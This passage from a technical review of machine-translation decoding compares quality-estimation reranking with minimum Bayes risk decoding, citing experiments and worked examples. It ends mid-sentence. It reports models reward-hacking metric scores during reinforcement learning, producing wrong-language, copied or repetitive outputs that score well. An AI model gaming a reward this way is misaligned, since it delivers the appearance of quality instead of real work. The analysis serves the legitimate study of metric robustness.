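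In the experiments, translations in the wrong language or of the wrong length were rare at first but could surge late in training. With one version of COMET-QE as the reward, the reward rose while BLEURT fell in three of the four main settings, in some cases after an initial improvement. The worst result came from a 1.3-billion-parameter translation model on language pairs with little training data. Its average BLEURT score fell from 59.4 to 41.4. The damage did not show in its score on COMET, which is closely related to the reward metric. That score rose from 71.2 to 73.6.

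He and colleagues fixed this by adding checks that excluded a translation from training if it was in the wrong language or if its length relative to the source was outside an acceptable range. BLEURT in the same setting then rose to 65.9. Professional translators also compared another model's translations between English and Chinese before and after training with the checks. They judged the later version better or equally good in 92.5% of cases into Chinese and 87.3% into English. The checks don't detect hallucinations of normal length in the right language.

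Researchers still use QE metrics as rewards. *MT-R1-Zero* (2025) trains translation models with CometKiwi, either alone or combined with BLEU. Liu and colleagues used MetricX-24 and found that training could lead a model to repeat the source sentence. They added a score for how well the words of the source and the translation match in meaning, which penalizes both missing and extra content. But copied source words match perfectly, so a model could also exploit this score by copying the source. They therefore gave the lowest possible reward to outputs in the wrong language and used a second program to detect passages that mix languages.

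With all these checks, one 8-billion-parameter model's average score on a version of BLEU rose from 17.3 to 19.5 across 1,414 language directions. This is useful evidence because the reward did not use BLEU. Liu and colleagues also used the repaired score only to select the best of 32 samples, then trained the model on the selected outputs. This raised the BLEU score to 18.8, so the repaired scorer seems useful for selection as well.

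Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cobra Effect in Reference-Free Image Captioning Metrics*, first trained an image-captioning model on human captions, then used reinforcement learning to raise its score on one of five reference-free metrics. The training rewarded a sampled caption when it scored higher than the model's greedy output. All five metrics improved, with CLIPScore rising from 73.5 to 77.2. But the model's CIDEr score, which measures word overlap with human captions, fell from 110.5 to between 35.0 and 68.4, depending on the reward. Nearly all the captions had become repetitive or incoherent, including one that described a dog "on a rug with a white ball on a rug with a white ball".

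Ma and colleagues then retrained CLIPScore with these captions as examples of bad output. They tested it against the original and other metrics on sets of ten captions, five written by people and five flawed, and counted how often a human caption scored highest. Random choice would succeed half the time. The original CLIPScore succeeded 55.2% of the time and the retrained version 96.6%. Two of the other metrics succeeded only about 31% of the time, so they usually ranked a flawed caption first. Reinforcement learning on the retrained version's scores also improved a captioning model's output, according to GPT-4V, but they had no human ratings to confirm this.

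A standard test of agreement with human ratings would not have shown most of this improvement. For comparison, Ma and colleagues retrained CLIPScore on human captions alone. That version agreed slightly better with human ratings than the repaired version (57.4 against 56.3), but it ranked a human caption first in only 56.3% of the sets with flawed captions. The standard test contained no captions with the faults that reinforcement learning had exposed.

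## Scoring candidates against one another: minimum Bayes risk decoding

A single wrong score can decide the result of QE reranking, whereas MBR decoding selects a candidate only if a reference-based metric scores it well against many of the sampled translations.

### Expected utility and its estimate

The rule comes from decision theory, which recommends the option with the best average outcome when some facts are unknown. Here the unknown is the translation that a person would have written. Let u(y, r) be the utility, the score that the metric gives candidate y when r is the reference. If P(r | x) is the probability that a human translator would translate the source x as r, the expected utility of y is

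U(y) = Σ P(r | x) · u(y, r)

where the sum runs over every possible translation r. "Risk" means expected loss, so the candidate with the minimum risk is the one with the highest expected utility.

Nobody knows these probabilities, and there are far too many possible translations to sum over. Freitag and colleagues set out the two substitutions that make the rule usable. The translation model's probabilities replace those of human translators, and an average over S samples from the model replaces the sum. With N candidates y₁, …, y_N and S pseudo-references r₁, …, r_S, MBR decoding returns

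ŷ = argmax (1/S) Σⱼ u(yᵢ, rⱼ), for i = 1, …, N

The model's probabilities don't appear in this formula because the sampling already reflects them. If the model is three times as likely to produce one translation as another, the first appears about three times as often among the pseudo-references and has about three times the influence. Removing duplicates would lose this weighting.

The sampling error of the average shrinks with the square root of S, so halving the error takes four times as many pseudo-references. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* that, under certain assumptions, MBR decoding approaches the optimal choice at the same rate. But extra samples can't correct a difference between the model's probabilities and those of human translators.

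The result also depends on how much credit the utility gives to a near match. If it gives 1 to an identical text and 0 to anything else, a candidate's expected utility is its probability, as Eikema and Aziz (2022) point out in *Sampling-Based Approximations to Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*. MBR decoding then becomes a search for the most probable translation, which is often empty. With a utility that gives partial credit, different wordings of the same meaning raise one another's expected utility, even if each is improbable.

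### An example with four candidates

Suppose a source sentence means "The shop opens at nine" and a model produces four samples. A, B and C are sound paraphrases, while D is "Thank you for your visit." The invented scores below include a QE score for each candidate and a utility for each pair. Each row shows one candidate's scores against the others, and the MBR average excludes the candidate's comparison with itself.

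| Candidate | vs A | vs B | vs C | vs D | MBR average | QE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.667 | 0.84 |
| B | 0.90 | – | 0.84 | 0.25 | 0.663 | 0.83 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.84 | – | 0.25 | 0.647 | 0.82 |
| D | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | – | 0.250 | 0.88 |

QE reranking returns D because the QE metric overrates it slightly. MBR decoding returns A, and would do so even if D had a perfect QE score, since the MBR average doesn't use QE scores.

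D also does no harm as a pseudo-reference. It lowers the averages of A, B and C but preserves their order. Without D, they would average 0.875, 0.870 and 0.845. A's lead over B is so small that a slight error in the utility could reverse it, but either would be a good translation.

The average usually includes each candidate's comparison with itself. This adds almost the same amount to every candidate's score and matters little in a large pool.

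*Re-evaluating Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) describes the winner as the candidate at the centre of the samples, treating high utility as short distance. This description is useful but not exact, because many metrics give a different score when the candidate and the reference are swapped.

### Candidates and pseudo-references

Most implementations use the same samples as candidates and pseudo-references, but the formula doesn't require this. The candidates need to include at least one excellent translation, while the pseudo-references need to represent the range of translations people might write, even if none of them is excellent.

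Ohashi, Honda and colleagues (2024), in *On the True Distribution Approximation of Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding*, isolated the effect of pseudo-references by changing how they were sampled while keeping the sampling method for candidates fixed. They used 100 of each per sentence, with COMET as the utility. Epsilon sampling produced the best candidates, but nucleus sampling produced the best pseudo-references in all four language directions they tested. For German–English, the COMET score was 86.04 with pseudo-references from nucleus sampling, 85.89 with epsilon sampling and 85.62 with a list from beam search. These differences are small compared with the gain over ordinary beam search output, which scored 84.38.

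A few pseudo-references can be enough. Freitag and colleagues started with 1,000 samples per sentence and BLEURT as the utility, then kept all the candidates but only a few random pseudo-references. For English–German, five pseudo-references gave large gains over beam search on BLEURT, with 5,000 metric calls per sentence instead of a million. Reducing the number of candidates hurt results more. When they reduced both lists together, MBR decoding with eight samples for English–German and 13 for German–English still beat beam search. Random samples also worked better than the most probable ones.

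Eikema and Aziz found a similar pattern with BEER, an older metric that needs less computation. Using the same 405 samples as candidates and pseudo-references took 164,025 metric calls per sentence. Comparing 1,005 candidates with only 100 pseudo-references took 100,500 calls and gave better BEER scores for every language pair. When the number of metric calls is limited, it can therefore be better to compare more candidates with fewer pseudo-references.

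In a more recent test, the gains level off quickly as the number of pseudo-references grows. Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, translated from English into German with 256 candidates per sentence and COMET as the utility. The COMET score was 75.1 without MBR decoding, 82.3 with four pseudo-references, and 83.1 with either 32 or 256.

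All these results rely on automatic metrics, mostly the same metric that selected the translations, so they may overstate how well a few pseudo-references work.

### The cost of the comparisons

Scoring N candidates against S pseudo-references takes N × S metric calls, or N² when the same samples fill both roles. The time this takes depends on the metric's design. BLEURT processes each candidate together with each pseudo-reference, so it must run the full network on every pair. COMET embeds each text separately, so only a small final network has to run on every pair.

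COMET also allows a shortcut, because it embeds each reference separately. Vamvas and Sennrich (2024), in *Linear-time Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding with Reference Aggregation*, averaged the embeddings of all the pseudo-references and compared each candidate once with the average. With 1,024 samples, this cut the scoring time per segment from 23.1 seconds to 1.1. The average score on BLEURT, which was not used in the selection, fell only from 74.9 to 74.7, compared with 73.2 for beam search. The shortcut doesn't work with BLEURT as the utility, because BLEURT doesn't embed the reference separately.

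Faster scoring helps less when a large language model generates the candidates. In *Quit While You're Ahead*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested translation with models of 8 to 30 billion parameters and up to 512 candidates. Two existing methods that reduce only the scoring work made the whole process at most 5% faster. Their method, QUIT, generates candidates eight at a time and stops when the best score settles. With one setting, it made MBR decoding 1.5 to 2.7 times faster and QE reranking 3.4 to 4.1 times faster, with little change on most metrics.

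Their results also weakly suggest that large pools are riskier for reranking. For the largest model, a more aggressive early-stopping setting improved the reranked translations from −2.37 to −2.03 according to a language-model judge, whose best possible score is zero. The MBR translations scored almost the same with early stopping (−1.78) as without it (−1.79). These scores come from only one automatic judge, and another metric showed little change for either method. The sampling was also unusually risky, with a temperature of 1.2 and no cut-off for unlikely tokens.

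In MBR decoding, the pairwise scores can help to decide when to stop adding candidates. Garcia Gilabert and colleagues found that low average agreement among the candidates was generally the best sign that a larger pool would help. Measuring this agreement takes no extra metric calls, since MBR decoding has already compared every pair.

### Dependence on the generator

When the pseudo-references are poor translations, a high average means only that a candidate resembles other poor translations. This may be why human raters scored MBR decoding below beam search when Freitag and colleagues used a small translation model. To see whether the source of the candidates or of the pseudo-references mattered more, they also combined candidates from one model with pseudo-references from the other. The table gives the selected translations' BLEURT scores against a human reference.

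| Candidates from | Pseudo-references from | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|
| Large model | Large model | 79.0 |
| Large model | Small model | 76.2 |
| Small model | Large model | 73.0 |
| Small model | Small model | 70.5 |

Taking the pseudo-references from the small model lowered the score by 2.8 points, while taking the candidates from it lowered the score by 6.0. Good pseudo-references can't make up for a lack of good candidates. But even with the small model's pseudo-references, the large model's candidates scored well above the 71.6 of its beam search output.

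Human raters did not assess the two mixed combinations, and the BLEURT scores call for caution. With the small model in both roles, MBR decoding scored higher than beam search on BLEURT but much lower with human raters, so BLEURT overrated the selected translations even when it compared them with a human-written reference.

With the large model, choosing candidates by pseudo-references gave slightly higher BLEURT scores than choosing them by a human reference. Freitag and colleagues tested this on a set with two human translations of each sentence. From the same 1,000 candidates that MBR decoding used, they picked the one that scored highest on BLEURT against the first human translation, then scored it against the second. These picks averaged 0.774, while the candidates chosen by MBR decoding, without any human translation, averaged 0.789. With the two human translations swapped, the scores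 were 0.779 and 0.790.

A likely reason is that a single reference contains one translator's choices of wording, and a candidate that matches those may not match another translator's. An average over 1,000 pseudo-references depends much less on any one wording. So the comparison shows only that many decent references can be better than one good one, not that a model's translation is a better reference than a person's.

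It also doesn't mean the selected translations were as good as human ones. One human translation scored 0.756 on BLEURT with the other as the reference, below the 0.790 for MBR decoding. But professional translators found far fewer errors in that human translation, with an MQM score of 0.39 against 1.66 for MBR decoding (lower is better).

To test more directly how well pseudo-references stand in for human ones, Ohashi and colleagues measured how unusual a human translation looked among the pseudo-references. MBR decoding worked better with sampling methods that made the human translation look less unusual. The rank correlation with the final COMET scores was between 0.89 and 0.94 when they used the distance from the human translation to its 25 nearest pseudo-references, but at most 0.37 when they used the distance to all 100. They conclude that some pseudo-references can be far from the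 human translation without doing much harm if enough others are close. This fits the effect of D in the example, but the correlations are based on only six sets of pseudo-references per language direction.

Averaging can cancel errors only if the pseudo-references don't all produce the same error. Kamigaito, Deguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity Explains Inference Scaling Laws*, express this as an equation:

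squared error of the average = average squared error of the individual scores − variance of those scores

Suppose a candidate's correct score is 0.8. If two pseudo-references give it scores of 0.6 and 0.9, the average of 0.75 is only 0.05 too low. If they give it 0.9 and 1.0, the average is 0.15 too high. The average squared error of the individual scores is 0.025 in both cases, but the errors partly cancel only in the first. A larger set of pseudo-references therefore helps less when its members are very similar, because their errors are less likely to cancel.

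### Copied and hallucinated samples

Müller and Sennrich (2021), in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, tested whether MBR decoding avoids outputs that are probable but unlike the other samples. They used up to 100 samples per sentence and utility functions based on word or character overlap.

In one experiment, Müller and Sennrich added training examples in which the "translation" was a copy of the source sentence. Beam search is known to reproduce such copies too often. When about 10% of the training examples were copies, around half of the beam search translations were copies, compared with fewer than 10% of the MBR translations. When copies made up 5% to 25% of the training data, MBR decoding scored much higher than beam search, by more than 10 BLEU points for Arabic–German. A copy in the pool had low average utility because most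 of the other samples were real translations that shared few words with it. Müller and Sennrich acknowledge that the test is artificial, since copies are easy to remove from training data.

They also trained a German–English model on medical texts and tested it on subtitles, legal texts, IT texts and the Koran. Models often hallucinate on unfamiliar kinds of text. MBR decoding returned fewer hallucinations than beam search and had better chrF scores in two of the four domains. But the test counted a translation as a hallucination only if it had almost no character sequences in common with the human translation, so a fluent translation with one invented detail wouldn't count.

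Despite this robustness, MBR decoding didn't outscore beam search on texts similar to the training data, though the gap narrowed as the number of samples grew. So even a simple overlap metric can keep out copies and unrelated text, but choosing the best of several reasonable translations seems to require a better utility.

### The choice of utility

Professional translators' ratings support this. Freitag and colleagues tested several utilities for MBR decoding on samples from their large model, including YiSi, which compares word embeddings and was not trained on human ratings. The table shows the MQM scores, where lower is better.

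| Method | English–German | German–English |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 2.03 | 0.35 |
| MBR with BLEU | 1.86 | 0.32 |
| MBR with chrF | 2.14 | 0.38 |
| MBR with YiSi | 2.45 | 0.31 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 1.66 | 0.27 |

BLEURT gave the best result in both directions, and its improvement over beam search was statistically significant for English–German. With chrF, MBR decoding was worse than beam search in both directions.

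Even a good utility makes errors, and MBR decoding can select outputs that benefit from them. In Soetedjo and colleagues' experiment with 256 pseudo-references, COMET scores rose by 8.0 points when COMET was the utility but by only 2.0 when BLEURT was. BLEURT scores rose by 7.4 points with BLEURT as the utility and by 3.3 with COMET. Part of the gain from using a metric as the utility was therefore probably specific to that metric. To reduce this effect, Soetedjo and colleagues propose keeping only the main patterns in the table of pairwise scores before averaging, assuming that the smaller variations are mostly noise.

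Length bias is easier to trace. If the candidate is "The shop opens" and the reference is "The shop opens at nine", a utility that measures precision, the share of the candidate's words found in the reference, gives the candidate 100%, because all three of its words appear in the reference. A utility that measures recall, the share of the reference's words found in the candidate, gives it 60%, because it contains only three of the reference's five words.

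MBR decoding inherits the length bias of its metric. In Müller and Sennrich's Danish–Esperanto test, the human translations averaged 11.9 tokens. The selected translations averaged 10.6 with a version of chrF that favours precision and 12.5 with one that favours recall. When Müller and Sennrich scored each pair in both directions and combined the scores, the bias towards long translations disappeared, but the results were slightly too short, at 11.5 tokens.

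Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, examined the effect of direction more generally. Standard MBR decoding scores the candidate against the pseudo-reference, and their version also scores the pseudo-reference against the candidate. It splits the pairwise scores into four terms. Two measure how well each text fits the other, and two measure how much weight each text has overall. An exponent on each term adjusts its influence, and standard MBR decoding is one setting of these exponents.

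They tested four utilities on 12 combinations of language direction and test set. Giving more weight to the reversed comparison generally lowered the scores for BLEU and chrF, and for COMET once the weight exceeded 0.25. Scores for BERTScore, which compares the word embeddings of two texts, mostly improved. But BERTScore gives the same result in both directions, so the improvement must come from how the method rescales and weights the scores.

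The practical gain was small. When Sakai and colleagues chose the best weights on a 2022 English–German test set and applied them to the 2023 one, chrF was 50.18, compared with 50.05 for standard MBR decoding.

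## Why agreement with other samples blocks some exploits

Some of a metric's errors vary from one pseudo-reference to the next, and these tend to cancel when MBR averages the scores. Other errors raise a candidate's score in every comparison, so agreement with other samples protects less against them.

### A simplified model

Write the utility of candidate yᵢ against pseudo-reference rⱼ as

u(yᵢ, rⱼ) = s(yᵢ, rⱼ) + b(yᵢ) + eᵢⱼ

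Here s is the genuine similarity between the two texts. The bias b is the amount by which the metric overrates the candidate in every comparison, perhaps because the candidate is very fluent or has a length that the metric favours. The noise e is specific to the pair and averages out to zero. The candidate's MBR score is the average over all the pseudo-references:

s̄(yᵢ) + b(yᵢ) + ēᵢ

A larger pool shrinks the average noise ē but leaves b as it was. With enough pseudo-references, a bad candidate B therefore beats a good candidate G when

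b(B) − b(G) > s̄(G) − s̄(B)

In other words, B's advantage in bias has to exceed its deficit in average similarity to the pool.

A QE score also combines a signal with a bias. Let d(y) be the part of a candidate's quality that the QE metric detects, and let c(y) be the metric's bias. Under QE reranking, B beats G when

c(B) − c(G) > d(G) − d(B)

B's bias advantage now has to exceed only the quality gap the metric detects, which can be much smaller than the real one. In the invented figures below, B has a bias advantage of 0.15 under both rules.

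| Bad candidate B | Deficit in similarity | Deficit in detected quality | MBR decoding returns | QE reranking returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent text unrelated to the source | 0.60 | 0.10 | G | B |
| Good translation with a wrong date | 0.03 | 0.05 | B | B |
| Mistranslation found in most samples | −0.10 | 0.20 | B | G |

Agreement protects best against candidates that differ greatly from the rest of the pool. In the earlier four-candidate example, the off-topic candidate would have needed about 0.42 extra on every comparison to win. A wrong date barely changes a sentence's similarity to the other samples, so a small bias can be enough to make it win. If most of the pool contains the same mistake, the bad candidate can win without any bias.

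The model is only approximate, because real errors may not add up this way and the two rules use different metrics with different biases. The model also counts the part of the score that depends only on the candidate as bias, but some of that part may be a correct judgement of the candidate. Ichihara and colleagues note that metrics such as COMET and MetricX learn to compare two texts and to estimate quality at the same time.

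Their proofs support the main point, though under different assumptions: adding pseudo-references doesn't remove the possible loss that comes from errors in the utility.

### What averaging removes

Suppose the noise in each comparison has a standard deviation of 0.10, and 100 candidates are equally good. With one pseudo-reference, the highest score is too high by 0.25 on average. With 100 pseudo-references and independent errors, it is too high by only 0.025. Averaging over pseudo-references therefore reduces the optimizer's curse described earlier, but only for errors that vary between comparisons.

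The hub text found for COMET scores well against almost any reference, so it is an extreme example of a bias that stays in b.

Using several metrics together can also reduce b if they overrate different candidates. Kamigaito and colleagues treat MBR decoding as an ensemble in which each pseudo-reference provides a separate estimate of a candidate's quality. Their analysis suggests that changing either the pseudo-references or the metric can make these estimates more varied. It also implies that averaging helps less when the metric is already very accurate, because there is little error left to cancel.

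Correcting for b with a single metric is harder, because its scores combine bias with genuine similarity. Sakai and colleagues' version of MBR decoding has an adjustable weight for each candidate's overall score, but that score comes from the same comparisons, so it also combines the two. One possible check is to score each candidate against references for unrelated source sentences. A candidate that still scored unusually well would probably have a high b.

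### What the generator adds

A QE metric has to infer from the source what a correct translation would contain. In MBR decoding, each pseudo-reference is already the generator's attempt at a translation, so the utility only has to compare texts in the same language. If the source contains a rare word that the generator usually translates correctly, most pseudo-references will contain the right translation. A candidate that mistranslates the word is then less similar to them, even if the metric can't interpret it in the source.

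Agreement with other samples blocks some exploits even without averaging, because a single sample used as a pseudo-reference brings in some of the generator's knowledge. Averaging over many poor pseudo-references mostly repeats the generator's mistakes.

A generator trained on ordinary translations has no particular tendency to produce outputs that a metric overrates, so these outputs will usually be rare in the pool and get little support from the other samples. But if developers have trained the generator on the metric's scores, overrated outputs may be common among both the candidates and the pseudo-references.

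Drawing samples from several models reduces dependence on any single one. In *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk*, Daheim, Meister and colleagues (2025) note that when training data is limited, many different parameter settings may fit it about equally well. They therefore combined the outputs of several versions of a model, which improved the selected texts and reduced hallucinations. The gains were closely related to how much the models' predictions differed. In the simplified model, a mistake made by only one version gets less support from the pool.

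### The pull towards typical outputs

MBR decoding also favours typical candidates because they resemble more of the pool. This helps exclude hallucinations, which often differ from one another as well as from the good translations. But the rule penalizes rare candidates even when they are better than the others.

Suppose 95% of the samples translate an idiom plainly, and 5% use a more natural equivalent that a human translator would prefer. Let the utility be 0.85 between two translations of the same kind and 0.65 between translations of different kinds. The average scores are then

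plain translation: 0.95 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.65 = 0.84

natural equivalent: 0.05 × 0.85 + 0.95 × 0.65 = 0.66

The better translation loses by 0.18, and a larger pool wouldn't change this. QE reranking scores each candidate alone, so it doesn't penalize a translation for differing from the others. If the QE metric scores the better translation highest, that translation needs to appear only once among the candidates.

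The size of the penalty depends on the utility. An ideal metric would use the pseudo-reference only to work out the intended meaning, and would score the natural equivalent highly even when the pseudo-reference is a plain translation. A metric based on word overlap would penalize it heavily. Better metrics reduce this penalty in MBR decoding, but it is unlikely to disappear while they still reward similar wording.

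Selecting for agreement probably has a bigger downside in tasks that allow several very different kinds of answer. *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2025) argues that MBR decoding works well for translation because the source limits how much the outputs can vary. In dialogue or instruction-following, the selected output may fall between several plausible kinds of answer, so that it represents the samples as a whole but isn't the best example of any one kind.

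### Averaging over versions of the source

An average doesn't have to involve other translations. Lyu, Kamigaito and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Power of Source*, keep the QE metric but score each candidate against several versions of the source sentence. Their method, source-based MBR, selects

ŷ = argmax (1/K) Σₖ QE(xₖ, yᵢ), for i = 1, …, N

where x₁, …, x_K are the original source and paraphrases of it. With only the original source, K is 1 and the rule is ordinary QE reranking.

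The experiments used CometKiwi as the QE metric, with 16 paraphrases of each source, and compared the results with MBR decoding using COMET. Conventional translation models produced 400 candidates by beam search, and a large language model specialised for translation produced 128 by epsilon sampling. The table shows MetricX-24 error scores, where lower is better.

| Generator and language pair | QE reranking | MBR decoding | Source-based MBR |
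|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, English–German | 3.22 | 3.50 | 3.09 |
| Conventional, English–Russian | 4.27 | 5.17 | 4.14 |
| Language model, English–German | 2.56 | 2.46 | 2.44 |
| Language model, Chinese–English | 1.89 | 1.90 | 1.87 |

Source-based MBR scored best in all four settings, and its improvement over QE reranking was statistically significant in the first three. But the gains were small and levelled off quickly as sources were added. For the conventional English–German model, the error score fell from 3.22 with one source to 3.12 with six and 3.09 with 17, and was still 3.09 with 33.

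Source-based MBR averages scores without using the generator's other samples as pseudo-references, so it does not favour typical outputs. It can reduce errors that depend on the exact wording of the source, but a translation that CometKiwi overrates for almost any source would keep its advantage. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that their method could make this problem worse by selecting "universal translations" unrelated to the source.

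They suggest that QE metrics rely too much on the phrasing of one source sentence. They report that as they added paraphrases, the selected translations' average QE score with the original source fell from 81.28 to 80.54. This drop is weak evidence, because ordinary QE reranking already picks the candidate with the highest score for the original source, so any other choice can only match or lower that score.

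The results for standard MBR decoding fit the argument about the generator's knowledge better. Standard MBR did clearly worse than QE reranking with the conventional models but about as well with the large language model. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to better pseudo-references, and Finkelstein and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they moved from a small model to PaLM-2. But Lyu and colleagues also changed how they generated the candidates, so the stronger generator may not be the only cause. They had no human ratings, and MetricX shares some training data with the metrics used for selection.

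### MBR scores as quality estimates

An MBR score doesn't require a human reference, so it can also serve as a QE metric. Naskar, Deutsch and Freitag (2023), in *Quality Estimation using Minimum Bayes Risk*, used it to rate translations from other systems. For each source sentence, they sampled up to 256 pseudo-references from their own translation model. They scored the other system's translation against each one and averaged the scores.

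They tested the method on translations that professional translators had rated with MQM. The table shows how often each metric agreed with the human ranking of two translations of the same source.

| Metric | English–German | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX with pseudo-references | 59.8% | 53.1% |
| CometKiwi | 57.2% | 50.9% |
| MetricX with a human reference | 60.5% | 54.4% |

Pseudo-references gave MetricX most of the accuracy it had with a human reference. But its advantage over CometKiwi didn't hold on every measure. For Chinese–English, CometKiwi's scores had a higher linear correlation with human scores (0.509 against 0.452).

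The number of pseudo-references made little difference. With 64 instead of 256, the English–German figure was 59.9%. When Naskar and colleagues took the pseudo-references from PaLM-2 instead of their own model, it fell to 57.7%. At these pool sizes, the remaining errors evidently came more from the metric and the model than from having too few samples. Naskar and colleagues warn that biases in the utility carry over to the score, and suggest that the model supplying the pseudo-references should be better than the systems being judged.

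Researchers have also used the score to measure a model's uncertainty. If even the best candidate has a high expected loss, the samples disagree and the model may not have a reliable answer. Daheim and colleagues found that the score can help a system decide when to abstain, for example by passing a difficult input to a human expert. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) reports a similar measure, Bayes risk, for the answers its method selects.

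These connections make the contrast between the two rules less sharp. QE reranking is source-based MBR with a single source, and standard MBR decoding is reranking by a QE metric that uses the generator's samples as pseudo-references. Deutsch and colleagues argue that anyone can search for the output that a reference-free metric scores highest. Their argument therefore applies to MBR scores as well, since someone who can obtain the pseudo-references can search for a text that scores well against all of them. Exploitation depends on which information the score uses and whether the candidates can gain from the same errors in that information.

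### Correlations with human ratings

If pseudo-references add useful information, an MBR score should agree with human ratings better than a QE score from a similar metric does. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, provide data to test this. They drew 128 translations per source from Gemini 1.0 Pro, a large language model, and used many selection methods to choose among them. Human raters then marked errors in the selected translations for 400 source segments in each of six language pairs.

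Kovacs and colleagues scored the rated translations with MetricX against the 128 samples, with MetricX-QE, and with MetricX against a human reference. The table shows the Kendall correlation between each set of scores and the human scores. This correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

| Language pair | MetricX with pseudo-references | MetricX-QE | MetricX with a human reference |
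|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English | 0.289 | 0.291 | 0.252 |
| English–German | 0.089 | 0.046 | 0.065 |
| English–Hausa | 0.111 | 0.093 | 0.077 |
| English–Swahili | 0.211 | 0.166 | 0.192 |
| English–Hindi | 0.097 | 0.065 | 0.087 |
| English–Malayalam | 0.149 | 0.130 | 0.154 |

MetricX with pseudo-references had a higher correlation than MetricX-QE in five of the six language pairs, and the two were almost equal for Chinese–English. COMET-22 with pseudo-references also did better than CometKiwi-22 in five pairs. XCOMET-XXL, a larger metric from the same family, did better with pseudo-references than CometKiwi-23-XXL in all six.

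MetricX also had a higher correlation in five language pairs when it used the pseudo-references instead of the human reference. This may be partly due to the quality of the human references, which the raters scored below the greedy decoding output in every language pair.

All the correlations are low, and Kovacs and colleagues describe the comparison as an imperfect simulation of selection. The raters saw mainly translations that MBR decoding, QE reranking or a combination of metrics had selected, not all 128 samples. This biased sample includes the top-ranked candidates of both MetricX and MetricX-QE. Those candidates' scores are especially likely to be too high, and it's unclear which metric this affects more.

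We also can't tell from the comparison how much of the advantage comes from blocking exploits. The simplified model predicts that agreement helps most with candidates far from the rest of the pool, but the correlations cover good and bad translations together. They support the claim that pseudo-references contain useful information more strongly than the claim that agreement blocks any particular kind of error.

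Ordinary translations gave a different result. *Results of WMT23 Metrics Shared Task* (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2023) compared metrics on competing systems' translations, most of which these metrics had not selected. MetricX-23-QE had an average correlation of 0.800 with human ratings, compared with 0.788 for Naskar and colleagues' MBR-based metric and 0.782 for CometKiwi. The MBR-based metric used an older version of MetricX, which may explain the difference. Still, an MBR score isn't always more accurate than a trained QE metric.

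### A test on a known fault

Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, tested whether agreement with other samples prevents a specific QE error. They needed reference translations for the many language pairs in the 2026 WMT evaluation that had no human references. Seven models produced up to 26 translations of each document, and the researchers chose the one with the best combined ranking on MetricX-24 and CometKiwi. A language-identification program then flagged 154 of the 3,277 selected translations as being in the wrong language. Most were in fluent Russian or Ukrainian instead of Kazakh, Belarusian or Armenian.

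The researchers also took the three highest-ranked translations of each document and chose among them by MBR decoding, with COMET as the utility. This reduced the number of flagged documents to 87, some of which were Indonesian texts that the program had mistaken for Malay. Without those texts, the count fell by about half, from 145 to 74.

| Target language | Flagged after QE selection | Flagged after MBR decoding |
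|---|---|---|
| Kazakh | 54 | 36 |
| Belarusian | 63 | 29 |
| Armenian | 14 | 1 |

This was a difficult test for MBR decoding because each candidate could be compared with only two others, and the QE metrics had already chosen all three. With a larger pool, MBR decoding might have excluded more of the wrong-language translations, if most of the pool was in the right language.

The QE scores fit the simplified model well. On MetricX, the wrong-language translations that won usually scored only slightly higher than the best correct-language one. The metric penalized the wrong language so little that a slight advantage elsewhere was enough to win. When Kanojia and colleagues subtracted a penalty for the wrong language from the QE score, no flagged documents remained.

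Agreement couldn't rule out translations in the wrong language, because several models had made the same mistake. When two of the three shortlisted translations were in Russian, they could raise each other's scores above that of the one in Kazakh.

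## Exploits that agreement does not block

MBR decoding failed in the test on wrong-language translations when several candidates had the same fault. It can also fail when the metric scores a text too highly against every pseudo-reference, or when a serious difference between two texts hardly changes the score.

### Errors that most samples share

In the earlier shop example, three accurate paraphrases beat an unrelated sentence. Suppose instead that the generator usually gets the verb wrong. Candidates P, Q and R say in different words that the shop closes at nine, and only A correctly says that it opens at nine. The scores are again invented.

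| Candidate | vs P | vs Q | vs R | vs A | MBR average | QE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (closes) | – | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.827 | 0.58 |
| Q (closes) | 0.90 | – | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.823 | 0.57 |
| R (closes) | 0.88 | 0.87 | – | 0.70 | 0.817 | 0.56 |
| A (opens) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | – | 0.700 | 0.85 |

MBR decoding returns P, which is wrong. It would do so even if its utility measured similarity perfectly, because P, Q and R mean the same thing. QE reranking returns A, because this QE metric gives a low score to translations that contradict the source.

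A larger pool makes this worse. Suppose 60% of the generator's translations wrongly use "closes", and the utility depends only on whether two translations use the same verb. MBR decoding then returns a translation with the pool's more common verb. It is wrong 68% of the time with five samples, 85% with 25 and 98% with 101, compared with 60% for a single random sample.

*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) analyses a similar problem for classifiers that vote on a label. The consensus can be wrong only where at least half of them share an error. With two possible labels, the rate at which a classifier disagrees with the consensus is

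its own error rate + the consensus error rate − 2 × the rate of shared errors

Suppose the consensus is wrong on 8% of inputs. A classifier that makes the same errors, plus errors on another 2% of inputs, disagrees with the consensus only 2% of the time. A classifier that is wrong on just 4% of inputs, all of which the consensus gets right, disagrees 12% of the time. Choosing by agreement would favour the first classifier, although it makes more than twice as many errors.

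In MBR decoding, a shared error can win with less than half of the pool, because similarity is a matter of degree. Suppose the wrong translations are all literal and score 0.90 against one another, while the correct ones vary more in wording and score 0.80. Any wrong translation scores 0.70 against any correct one. If p is the share of wrong translations in a large pool, they have the higher average when

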